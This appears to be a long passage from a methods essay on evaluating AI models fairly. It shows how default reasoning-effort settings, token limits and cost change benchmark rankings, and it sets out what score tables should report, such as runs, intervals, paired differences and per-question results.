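| OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 | medium (GPT-5 Pro: high only) |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | none |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | medium |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | medium |
| Most Claude models, including Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high |
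| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no reasoning tokens returned |

A table of scores at default settings can therefore combine models that reasoned at length with models that didn't reason at all.

### Defaults other than effort

Providers and harnesses also set an output limit. Gull and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, except for one model whose host allowed only 16,384. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, reached the limit without giving an answer on 99 of 2,250 engineering problems. It ranked seventh of eleven models when these counted as failures, and first when they scored every model only on its readable answers. Neither rank is quite fair, because the first method partly reflects the testers' limit and the second leaves out problems on which GLM-5.3 reasoned longest.

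A token limit that is more than enough for one model at its default settings can be too low for another at its own defaults. Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels, and recommends 128,000 for coding agents that use Sonnet 5.5.

Testers often also leave temperature at the provider's default, as Gull and colleagues did. Temperature can change a score by many points, as it did with DeepSWE-preview.

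Some defaults affect only certain kinds of test. In a conversation with several turns, GPT-5.6 by default has access to its reasoning from earlier turns, while OpenAI's earlier models do not. On a benchmark with such conversations, a difference in scores between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 at default settings may partly reflect this access. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, another new feature of GPT-5.6 is that it keeps images at their original size under the automatic setting, which could help it read small print in a chart.

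### How far defaults move a ranking

The 4.5-point gain in the example comes from *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 questions about charts that professionals use, such as survival curves and wind maps. It tested twelve models at default and elevated effort, with 20 attempts per question. The elevated level was the highest or close to it, and its name varied by company. Eleven models scored higher with more effort. The median change was +4.5 points, and the changes ranged from −0.6 for Grok 4.5 to +15.5 for GPT-5.4.

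Their 95% intervals extend only about one point to each side, so they can reflect only variation between runs on these 100 charts. For the top model, which scored 45%, an interval that applied to other charts of the same kind would extend more than eight points to each side. But variation between runs is the right basis for judging whether effort changed the scores on this benchmark. On that basis, nine of the gains are clear, while the changes for Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 are too small to distinguish from chance.

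The table shows five of the models. The default levels come from the providers' documentation and apply if Garre and colleagues did not change the setting.

| Model | Default level | Score at default (%) | Score at elevated effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | high | 29.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | unknown | 23.6 | 24.4 |
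| GPT-5.4 | none | 14.1 | 29.6 |

At default settings, GPT-5.5 appears to be twice as good as GPT-5.4 at reading charts. When both run at xhigh reasoning effort, its lead shrinks from 14.4 points to 1.4, which is within the variation between runs. OpenAI raised the default effort from none to medium between the two releases, which probably explains much of the apparent progress. The exact share is unknown because this comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 at medium.

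The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5 depends just as heavily on the settings. Fable 5 leads by 15.4 points if both use their defaults and by 5.2 points if both use elevated effort. The two are level if GPT-5.4 uses xhigh and Fable 5 uses its default, but Fable 5 leads by 20.7 points if GPT-5.4 uses its default and Fable 5 uses max. Anyone compiling a table from several sources could get any of these four results.

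Muse Spark 1.1 leads GPT-5.4 by 9.5 points at default settings but trails it by 5.2 at xhigh, a reversal like that of Models A and B in the example. Seven of the 66 pairs among the twelve models change order between the two settings, although some of those pairs have scores too close to rank reliably.

The gains also seem to depend on each model's default effort level. GPT-5.4, which defaults to "none", gained 15.5 points. The four OpenAI models that default to "medium" gained 6.4 points on average, and the four Claude models that default to "high" gained 4.3. A low default may leave more room for improvement, but this evidence is weak because there are few models and each default level appears at only one company. A Claude default can also mean that thinking is off, as on Opus 4.7, so the comparison may have changed both effort and thinking.

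Garre and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps less when a model has misread the chart, because the model then reasons from the wrong value instead of looking at the chart again. The size of these gains is therefore not a reliable guide to the gains on other benchmarks.

Gull and colleagues changed fewer settings and still altered the ranking. They tested eleven models on 2,250 engineering problems generated from 150 templates. Three models did not reason by default, so the team also ran those three at medium effort. They kept the other eight at their defaults because seven already reasoned and the eighth, Qwen3-235B-2507, has no reasoning mode.

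| Model | Score at default (%) | Score at medium (%) | Rank of 11 | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.2 | 96.9 | 10th → 5th | 632 → 1,256 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.2 | 94.2 | 9th → 8th | 797 → 5,556 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.8 | 91.7 | 8th → 9th | 653 → 1,485 |

At default settings, the eleven models fell into two groups, with each of the top six significantly better than each of the bottom five. The top six had all used reasoning, and four of the bottom five had not. The split therefore nearly matched whether reasoning was on or off, though it could be mistaken for a split between strong and weak models. With reasoning turned on for three of the models, the groups merged into a gradual order, and eight of the 55 pairs of models changed places.

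The variation between repeated runs was much smaller than these shifts. Gull and colleagues repeated part of the test three more times with four of the lower-ranked models, and the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. Changing the reasoning setting reversed the order of at least one pair of models that differed significantly, while repeating the test, rewording the questions or changing the marking tolerance never did.

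A smaller experiment with larger models gave a similar result. On 450 of the problems, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% at its default setting, behind DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.8%. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.7%.

### The same label

Setting both models to "high" avoids comparing them at different default effort levels. It also shows what happens when a user who always picks "high" switches from one model to the other. But the label does not correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning.

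Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, measured how much reasoning the labels produced. They asked models to sort the papers cited in 72 surveys of AI research into categories. Each model worked at the lowest and the highest effort its service accepted, with identical prompts, and they recorded the average number of reasoning tokens per request:

| Model | At lowest effort (none or minimal) | At high effort |
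|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3,791 | 12,797 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10,182 | 10,164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,717 | 7,771 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,190 | 4,187 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4,091 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 2,541 |
| Grok-4 | 970 | 924 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not reported | not reported |

At the "high" effort setting, Qwen3.8-Max used 14 times as many tokens as Grok-4. Even at its lowest setting, it used four times as many as Grok-4 at high. Changing the setting had almost no effect on how many tokens Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. An earlier Gemini service accepted an instruction to turn on thinking but didn't apply it. Zhang and colleagues noticed this because the outputs with and without the instruction were identical on all 72 surveys. They now log the tokens returned as well as the setting sent, and compare each model only with itself.

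Token counts also help readers judge whether a change in these models' scores came from more reasoning. From the lowest to the highest effort, three models improved at grouping papers as the experts had, and five got worse. The changes ranged from −1.7 to +2.6 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the second-largest gain, 2.1 points, but it reasoned the same amount at both settings. Its two results are effectively repeats of a single condition, so changes of this size can easily arise without any change in the amount of reasoning.

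The engineering benchmark shows a similar spread at medium effort. GPT-5.4 mini used a median of 516 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 812 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 4,754 for Gemma 4 26B. Gull and colleagues call these settings "matched", which is true in that all three models reasoned, though they reasoned for different lengths.

The same effort label can mean different things on different models, even from one company. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, so a given level produces a different amount of thinking than it did on Sonnet 5. It describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and says that Fable 5 at its lower settings often beats earlier models at xhigh. OpenAI advises developers who move to GPT-5.6 to test both their old effort level and the one below it, which suggests that it doesn't expect labels to carry over either.

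Some effort levels on one model have no equivalent on another. GPT-5.4 can answer without reasoning, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with effort set to "none", and users cannot turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5. Garre and colleagues used "high" as the elevated level for Grok, but on current Claude models "high" is only the third of five levels.

### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal time

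If effort labels are unreliable, a tester can match models by the resources they actually use. In this example, Models A and B each have four effort levels. A costs 10 dollars per million output tokens and B costs 20, ignoring input. The figures are invented, except for the three scores carried over from the example above.

| Effort | A: score (%) | A: tokens per question | A: cost (cents) | B: score (%) | B: tokens per question | B: cost (cents) |
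|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 64.0 | 2,000 | 2 | 67.0 | 2,000 | 4 |
| medium | 70.0 | 5,000 | 5 | 70.5 | 4,000 | 8 |
| high | 74.5 | 16,000 | 16 | 73.0 | 8,000 | 16 |
| max | 75.5 | 40,000 | 40 | 77.0 | 30,000 | 60 |

At high, B uses 8,000 tokens per question. A has no level that uses exactly this amount, so the tester has to estimate A's score from the levels on either side. Scores often rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of tokens. On that assumption, A's score at 8,000 tokens is

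$$70.0 + 4.5\times\frac{\ln(8{,}000/5{,}000)}{\ln(16{,}000/5{,}000)} \approx 71.8\%.$$

B leads by 1.2 points when both models use the same number of tokens, but when both cost 16 cents per question, A scores 74.5% and B scores 73.0%.

Matching tokens shows which model gets more out of a given length of text, but models given equal tokens can use very different amounts of compute. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can take more tokens in one model than in another. The computation per token differs far more. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) for each token, and Gemma 4 26B uses 3.8 billion. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the parameters used, so a Kimi token takes about 27 times as much. Prices vary by a similar factor. A million output tokens cost $4.50 from GPT-5.4 mini and $180 from GPT-5.4 Pro.

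A tester must also choose whether to match the average number of tokens models use or the maximum allowed per attempt. At a given effort level, a model can use few tokens on easy questions and many on hard ones. If the tester instead stops every attempt at 8,000 tokens, the model can't use tokens left over from easy questions on hard ones, and it may score lower than a model that averages 8,000.

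Matching cost is more useful to someone with a budget, and it measures models of different sizes in the same unit. But prices partly reflect commercial decisions. If B's developer halved its price, B would cost 8 cents at high effort instead of 16. A user could then afford 16,000 tokens from B for 16 cents. By the same kind of estimate, B would score about 75.1% with that many tokens and be ahead, even though neither model had changed. For open-weight models, the result also depends on which host's price the tester uses.

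Running a model as an agent adds the cost of input, much of which is the agent's own history, sent again with each call. Providers charge less for input they have stored from an earlier call, so the total cost depends on how well the harness reuses stored input. A comparison at equal cost is therefore partly a comparison of harnesses.

Equal time matters to people who are waiting for an answer, but it is the hardest condition to reproduce because response time depends on the host's machines and how busy they are. Developers can also pay more for a faster answer. For example, OpenAI offers a mode in which one instance of GPT-5.6 divides a task among several others that work in parallel, which can finish sooner without using fewer tokens.

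### Each model at its maximum

Running both models at their highest setting shows what each can do when cost and time don't matter. This is the right comparison for a scientist with one very hard problem, or for someone checking whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic recommends max mainly for measuring a model's ceiling and for the rare task where cost doesn't matter. In the invented data, B scores 77.0% at 60 cents per question, and A scores 75.5% at 40 cents.

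Setting effort to its highest level doesn't always make a model do the most work it can. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a separate "pro" mode, which does more work on each request and can be combined with any effort level. A tester who sets effort to max but leaves the mode at its default, standard, has not reached the model's maximum. The highest effort level also doesn't always give the best score. Claude Opus 5, for example, did not get its best FrontierCode score at its highest level.

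Among the best models on Chartography, moving from about 40% to 45% multiplied the cost per attempt several times. Some models at maximum effort wrote more than 20,000 tokens per question and still scored below cheaper ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 35.9%, just above Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort, at a fraction of most competitors' cost. A ranking by maximum score alone would not show this difference in cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash also served as the judge, but it marked answers against a key written by experts, so it had little room to favour its own answers.

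### The whole curve

All these methods compare one point for each model. A score-compute curve instead plots a model's score against everything it might spend.

Noam Brown, who has worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, argues for publishing curves of benchmark score against compute in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. As models improve, their performance depends increasingly on how much compute they use while answering. Longer reasoning, better harnesses and groups of cooperating models all raise scores further, at a higher cost. Brown therefore argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both ability and safety.

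At xhigh, GPT-5.4 was already almost as good as GPT-5.5 on Chartography. A reader who saw only their default scores would conclude that the ability to read charts had improved greatly in one release. Scores at just two effort settings per model are enough to prevent this mistake.

A company might test a new model for dangerous abilities with a small compute budget, find none, and release it to people who can use much more compute. For example, no model completed AISI's simulated network attack on a small token budget. Brown proposes that companies account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the rules they use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

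METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, reviewed in a note of July 2026 what one can calculate from such curves. It writes $s(x)$ for the score an agent reaches with expenditure $x$, in money, tokens or time. Several common measures are then ways of reducing the curve to a number:

| Measure | How to calculate it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | Choose $x$ and report $s(x)$ | Scores still rise at high expenditure, so the choice of $x$ matters |
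| Score at the plateau | Report $s(x)$ where more spending barely helps | The curve never levels off |
| Expenditure at a fixed score | Choose a score and report the least $x$ that reaches it | A weaker model never reaches that score |
| Returns to expenditure | Report how steeply the score rises with $x$ | The curve has no consistent shape |

If the curves are nearly flat, METR considers a plain score at a reasonable budget good enough. For example, AISI found that scores on HealthBench levelled off early, so a full curve there would add little. If scores keep rising, METR says a measure has to account for this.

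For someone choosing between models, METR's most useful measure is an expenditure-adjusted score, which requires the user to say what a correct answer is worth. If $U(s,x)$ is the value to the user of score $s$ at expenditure $x$, the adjusted score $\hat s$ is the free score that would be equally valuable:

$$U(\hat s, 0) = \max_{x} U\bigl(s(x), x\bigr).$$

In the simplest case, every correct answer is worth $v$ dollars and a wrong one is worth nothing. The user then picks the effort level with the highest $v\,s(x) - x$. If a correct answer is worth one dollar, A is best at medium, where an average question yields 70 − 5 = 65 cents, and B is best at low, where it yields 67 − 4 = 63 cents. The adjusted scores are 65% and 63%, so A is the better buy.

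If a correct answer is worth 20 dollars, A does best at high effort, where it yields 14.90 − 0.16 = 14.74 dollars. B does best at max effort and yields slightly more, 15.40 − 0.60 = 14.80 dollars. B becomes the better buy once a correct answer is worth more than about 17.60 dollars, so A is the better choice for someone sorting thousands of customer messages and B for someone checking expensive engineering plans.

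This calculation treats every extra percentage point as equally valuable, which METR warns may be wrong. Going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% nobody has to check the answers.

METR also describes measures that compare agents with people, such as the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human who spends the same amount. This measure can summarise a whole curve in one meaningful number, but it requires measuring people at several budgets too. It also cannot be used once the agent is better at every budget.

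### Objections to curves

The most practical objection is cost, since testing five effort levels instead of one can multiply the bill by five. For token budgets, AISI uses a shortcut, reading the scores at smaller budgets off one long attempt. This doesn't work for effort levels, because a model works differently at each level from the start. METR warns that even for token budgets, the shortcut is sound only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects.

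A tester with a fixed budget could do fewer runs at each effort level in order to test more levels, but each point on the curve would be noisier. With three runs at every level, the gap between A and B has a standard error of 1.4 points on these 200 questions. The measured gaps are 3.0 points at low effort, 0.5 at medium, 1.5 at high and 1.5 at max, and only the gap at low effort is statistically significant. In a real test, several of the apparent changes in which model leads could be due to chance.

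How the models compare also depends on the unit used for the curve's horizontal axis. When scores are plotted against tokens, B's curve is above or level with A's wherever both have data. When the same scores from the same runs are plotted against cost, A's curve is higher up to about 35 cents per question and B's is higher beyond that. Publishing tokens and prices separately lets readers draw either plot, although for a closed model they have to rely on the provider's token count. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 returned no count of reasoning tokens.

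When two models' curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. The crossing reflects a real difference between the models, which a leaderboard based on a single budget hides. If one model's curve is higher at every budget, that model ranks first, and this ranking is firmer than one based on any single pair of scores.

A model can also have more than one curve. GPT-5.6 has one in standard mode and another in pro mode, and using a different harness or a group of cooperating agents would add more. No tester can measure them all, but on Chartography, testing each model at two settings, the default and one near the maximum, was enough to show that GPT-5.4's default score was a poor indicator of what the model could do.

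## What a table must report for a fair comparison

Few published tables have room for four effort levels, token counts and prices for every model. Readers need only a shorter list of facts to judge which leads could be due to chance or settings. Testers already have nearly all of these facts when a test ends.

### Questions, runs and intervals

A table should report the number of questions and the number of runs separately. "600 answers" could mean 600 questions asked once or 200 questions asked three times, and the second gives a less precise estimate of how a model would perform on new questions.

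A table must state whether its scores describe only the benchmark's questions or also others like them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which announced its statistical guide AI 800-3 in February 2026, warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Model B's lead over Model A is significant only in benchmark accuracy. If the table doesn't state which accuracy it reports, readers can mistake a result about 200 questions for one about a whole subject.

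Give a 95% interval, and for generalized accuracy compute it by resampling questions. Zhou and colleagues do this in four steps, shown here for Model A:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, draw three results at random from its three runs, again allowing repeats.
3. Average all the results to get one simulated score.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

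In their simulations, these intervals contained the true value 94.9% to 95.6% of the time. Testers can skip step 2 and use each question's average instead, which works even with a single run. The intervals are then slightly narrower and contain the true value 93.5% to 94.8% of the time. Pooling all 600 answers would give Model A an interval of ±3.7 points instead of ±5.7. Small benchmarks and near-perfect scores still need the Wilson or Bayesian methods.

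For these 200 questions alone, the formula $\sqrt{w/(RN)}$ is safer than resampling the runs, because resampling only three runs makes the interval about 18% too narrow.

A table must also label its intervals. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects that most error bars from AI companies extend one standard error to each side. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers tend to treat it as near-certain. Some bars have no clear label. Arawjo cites a note from Anthropic that the bars come from "bootstrap sampling within problems", which leaves unclear whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, the phrase also means that the problems stayed fixed, so the bars would cover only variation between runs.

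For each lead of one model over another, the table must report the paired difference in scores and an interval for that difference, so that readers don't have to judge the lead by whether the two models' separate intervals overlap. The four steps above also work for a difference, as long as both models get the same draw of questions each time.

### Model, harness and settings

A table should name the exact model version, the provider, the test dates and the harness version. It should also note if the tested version is not the one on sale. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared format and public database for test results, shows why the harness matters. Meta's LLaMA 65B had two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because the testers had used different harnesses.

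The table should state the effort level the tester sent and whether it was the default. Reporting only "default" isn't enough because providers change their defaults, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for the values actually used at runtime. Because a host can ignore the effort setting, the table should also give the number of tokens each model used.

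A tester who tried several effort levels and kept the best should report how many they tried. NAAIMES advises choosing such settings on one part of the questions and reporting the score on a separate part, typically 20% to 30% of the total. This removes the bias from picking a lucky level, but on a benchmark of 200 questions it leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score and roughly doubles the standard error. Reporting every level tested avoids the bias without giving up any questions.

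A table should give the temperature and output limit for each model, because a single statement covering all of them is often wrong. Zhou and colleagues planned to use a temperature of 0.3 and a limit of 4,096 tokens for every model. But OpenAI's o4-mini didn't accept a temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and 20 requests to GPT-4.1 had a limit of 2,048. Zhou and colleagues list these exceptions, so readers can discount the affected comparisons.

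### Tokens, cost and unfinished answers

A table should report the average number of tokens and the average cost per question or task. Systems with equal scores can differ greatly in cost, even when they use the same model. Batzner and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in two agent harnesses, Codex and OpenClaw, but cheaper and faster in Codex. For agents, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* suggests adding the number of tool calls and retries.

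A table must report how many answers were empty or cut off, and how the harness scored them. Otherwise, readers may mistake the effect of a low output limit for a lack of ability. If a share $u$ of the answers was unfinished and counted as wrong, a model that scored $s$ would have scored between $s$ and $s+u$ had it finished them. GLM-5.3 gave no answer on 99 of 2,250 engineering problems, so the output limit could have lowered its score by up to 4.4 points.

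Technical failures belong in the same note. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some published tests of Pythia, an open model, they found that the official records for one benchmark contained only empty answers, each scored zero. In their own run, the model answered and scored low but above zero. Zhou and colleagues got no response to five requests, all for the same problem and model. They dropped that problem for every model, which kept the comparison fair and changed no score by more than 0.72 points.

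### Results for each question

A table should come with a file that lists the result of every attempt, because a paired test is impossible without this data. For Models A and B at one setting each, the file would hold 1,200 zeros and ones. Anyone could then compute the paired difference, test a different pair of models, or add a new model later without rerunning the old ones.

Benchmark makers may worry that publishing results will leak the questions into training data. But the file can identify each question by a code, without including its text or answer. These codes must be consistent. In one of the tests that Batzner and colleagues repeated, the same recipe selected different examples from the same dataset because a software step had changed their order. The two sets had no questions in common, so nobody could compare the results question by question.

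A table should at least come with the score of zero or one for each answer. Full transcripts are more useful because they can reveal copied solutions and grading errors, but they are larger and may contain the questions.

### The table of Models A and B, rewritten

A minimal version adds one column and a longer footnote to the ordinary table. The dates, output limit and counts of cut-off answers are invented, like the rest of the example.

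| | Model A | Model B | B − A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 70.0 | 73.0 | +3.0 (−1.4 to +7.4) |

*200 questions, three runs per model, December 1–3, 2026, on the developers' own services; model and harness versions in the results file. Default effort (A medium, B high), default temperature, limit of 128,000 output tokens. Paired interval for similar questions, from resampling questions. Cost per question: A 5 cents, B 16 cents. Cut-off answers (A none, B one of 600) count as wrong. The file gives the result of every attempt.*

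From this, a reader can tell that the test does not establish that B would lead on other questions of the same kind, and that B ran at a higher effort level and cost about three times as much. The table can't show which model would lead at the same effort level.

The full version answers that with two more columns of scores:

| | A, medium (default) | A, high | B, medium | B, high (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
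| Score (%) | 70.0 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 73.0 |
| 95% interval, similar questions | 64.3 to 75.7 | 68.8 to 80.2 | 64.8 to 76.2 | 67.3 to 78.7 |
| 95% interval, these 200 | 68.0 to 72.0 | 72.5 to 76.5 | 68.5 to 72.5 | 71.0 to 75.0 |
| Output tokens per question | 5,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per question (cents) | 5 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Cut-off answers, of 600 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The paired differences go in a second part:

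| Comparison | B − A (points) | 95% interval, similar questions | 95% interval, these 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its default | +3.0 | −1.4 to +7.4 | +0.2 to +5.8 |
| Both at medium | +0.5 | −3.9 to +4.9 | −2.3 to +3.3 |
| Both at high | −1.5 | −5.9 to +2.9 | −4.3 to +1.3 |

B clearly leads only on these 200 questions with both models at their defaults, and that lead disappears when they run at the same effort level. Someone who wants a cheap model can see that A at medium effort costs less than a third as much as B at high effort. The four cut-off answers could have added at most 0.7 points to A's score, so the output limit hardly affects the comparison.

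People testing agents might also report pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs. Model A at medium effort would have a pass^3 of about 61%. A model with a 70% chance of solving each task would have the same average score but a pass^3 of 34%. Users can plan more easily around a model that always fails the same tasks than around one that can fail on any task.

### How to spend a fixed budget

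Zhou and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of runs, $R = \sqrt{(w/b)(c_q/c_a)}$, where $c_q$ is the price of a new question and $c_a$ is the price of an attempt. If a new question costs 20 dollars and an attempt costs 10 cents, the best number of runs for measuring Model A's score, with $w = 0.06$ and $b = 0.15$, is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 200} \approx 9$.

For the paired gap between A and B, the best number is 14. The table shows the standard errors that a budget of 5,000 dollars would buy:

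| Runs | Standard error of A's score (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| 9 | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 14 | 2.57 | 1.77 |
| 30 | 2.64 | 1.82 |

Three runs are almost as good as nine for estimating a single model's score. For estimating the gap between two models' scores, going from one run to three helps a lot, and going from three to nine helps somewhat. Extra runs would help even more when comparing two versions of one model.

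A rough estimate of $w/b$ is enough to choose the number of runs, because precision changes little near the best number. Zhou and colleagues found that repeating attempts on their programming problems becomes worthwhile once a question costs about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. Their five runs would be best at a ratio of about 88. If the ratio were actually ten times that, five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best number of runs would.

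The ratio $w/b$ can differ between benchmarks even when average scores are similar. In NIST's analysis, models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their success varied more from question to question. A tester should therefore favor new questions for the tables and repeated runs for the fallacies.

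Most testers, however, use an existing benchmark instead of writing their own questions. Once they have run all of its questions, they must choose between doing more runs at the same settings and testing a second effort level.

Three more runs of Models A and B at their default effort levels would cost 126 dollars. They would narrow the 95% interval for the gap between the models from ±4.4 to ±3.9 points for similar questions, and from ±2.8 to ±2.0 points for these 200 questions alone. Three runs of each model at its other effort level would cost 144 dollars and would show that A gains 4.5 points at high effort and takes the lead. The money is better spent on the second level whenever a change in effort could plausibly move the gap by more than the extra runs would narrow its interval.

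A tester who can't do six runs per model can replace the third default run with one at another effort level. The standard error of A's default score for new questions rises only from 2.9 to 3.0 points, and the standard error of the gap rises from 2.2 to 2.4. The single run measures A's gain from effort on these questions with a standard error of 2.1 points, which is rough but enough to detect a large shift.

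More runs at one effort level are better when the setting is not in question. A company whose product runs at medium effort and that wants to know whether an update has made it worse should repeat the test at medium. The same applies if earlier tests show that effort hardly affects scores on the benchmark.

### What published guidance asks for

The main American document is NIST's draft AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their own tests of 14 models. They want repeated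 runs to be a basic requirement because a single run can't show consistency. For average scores, the draft's more flexible position is reasonable, because the best number of runs depends on the benchmark.

The draft also suggests that testers consider reporting results for individual questions. "Consider" is too weak, because these results take little effort to publish and add a lot to a comparison.

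In July 2026, NAAIMES advised testers to run several attempts per question and to report the number of attempts, the effort level, the provider and the uncertainty. The advice doesn't say what testers with little money should do first. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it gives no rule for judging a gap between models' scores.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for companies' own reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report must give the number of questions, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. For full credit, it must also state the temperature and the limits on tokens or time. The criterion for these settings doesn't name reasoning effort, which is a serious gap for current models. The checklist is also less suited to ranking models than to its own purpose. Its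 sample text describes a model that answers each question five times and keeps the best answer, which makes sense when looking for danger but would inflate a score in a comparison.

Software can do much of this reporting. The evaluation programs Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness save logs of each test, and Batzner and colleagues provide converters that turn these logs into their shared format. The format has fields for the provider, the temperature and the uncertainty, and an optional file of question-by-question results. By May 2026, their database held more than 200,000 results.

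A database can have a field for a setting that nobody fills in. Averaged over the 31 source formats in the database, the temperature and the output limit were each present 23% of the time. Many of these results came from papers and leaderboards that had never published the settings. Automatic logging therefore helps most when the tester shares the log rather than just copying a score from it.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,440 reasoning problems, lists each effort level as a separate result. It reports 18 models in 42 configurations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 6.2% of the problems at low effort, 16.0% at medium and 21.2% at high. The larger gpt-oss-120b solved 12.4%, 21.5% and 29.0%. The small model at high effort beat the large one at low effort by 8.8 points, so a table with one score per model could have made the small model look better.

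| Guidance or practice | On runs | On settings | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Weigh cost against uncertainty | Document the test's settings | Repeated runs as a requirement |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Use an interval that fits the target | Outside its subject | Effort and token limits |
| NAAIMES | Several per question; document the number | Report effort, sampling and provider | What to do first on a small budget |
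| McCaslin and colleagues | State the number, with uncertainty | Model version; limits and temperature for full credit | Effort by name; results for each question |
| Batzner and colleagues | Fields for uncertainty and repeated runs | Fields for temperature, limit and provider | Most fields are optional |
| Deveci and colleagues | No intervals in the main table | One score per effort level | Cost beside the score |

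A tester who wants a fair comparison has to combine NAAIMES, the best starting point for settings, with NIST's AI 800-3, the best starting point for choosing the right interval. A tester who claims that one model leads another also has to report the paired difference between their scores.

### Cost, crowded tables and hidden tokens

Most of these standards take only the time to write things down, and resampling uses answers a group already has. Testing a second effort level does cost money, and university groups may object that they can't afford it. On 200 agent tasks at five dollars an attempt, one extra run costs 1,000 dollars per model. With the run noise typical of coding agents and three default runs for comparison, that run would measure the effect of effort with a standard error of 2.7 points. It could reveal a jump as large as GPT-5.4's 15.5 points on charts, but not reliably a more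 typical one of 4.5. A group that can't afford the extra run can still publish a useful comparison of defaults if it says that is what it measured.

Small groups also gain the most when others publish results for each question, because analysing stored results costs almost nothing. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests and repeated runs.

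A table with ten models and four effort levels would be hard to read if it included every interval and setting. The main table can show one score per model, the difference from a chosen reference model, and the effort level, which takes one word and should stay even when the table is crowded. Everything else can go in a footnote and a file. For charts, Arawjo proposes a solid band for the 95% interval that fades out towards the 99.9% interval, so that readers don't treat its edge as a sharp boundary.

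If a service doesn't report how many hidden reasoning tokens a model used, the table should list the count as "not reported" rather than zero or a blank. The tester can still report the total output tokens on the bill and the cost per question. Comparing models at equal cost also remains possible, because it requires only the bill.

Safety testers may have good reason to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing the body's statement that it has seen them. The number of runs and the effort level will rarely be that sensitive.

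### What three runs at default settings can support

Someone who can afford only three runs of each model at its default can still make a limited claim. For Models A and B, it could read:

> In December 2026, Model B averaged 73.0% and Model A 70.0% over three runs of the same 200 questions. Each model ran at its default effort setting, which was high for B and medium for A. The 95% interval for B's lead on similar questions is −1.4 to +7.4 points, so this test does not show which model would do better on such questions.

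The tester may add that variation between runs would not easily explain the size of B's lead on these 200 questions. The tester cannot conclude that the models are equally good, because the interval includes leads of up to seven points for B.

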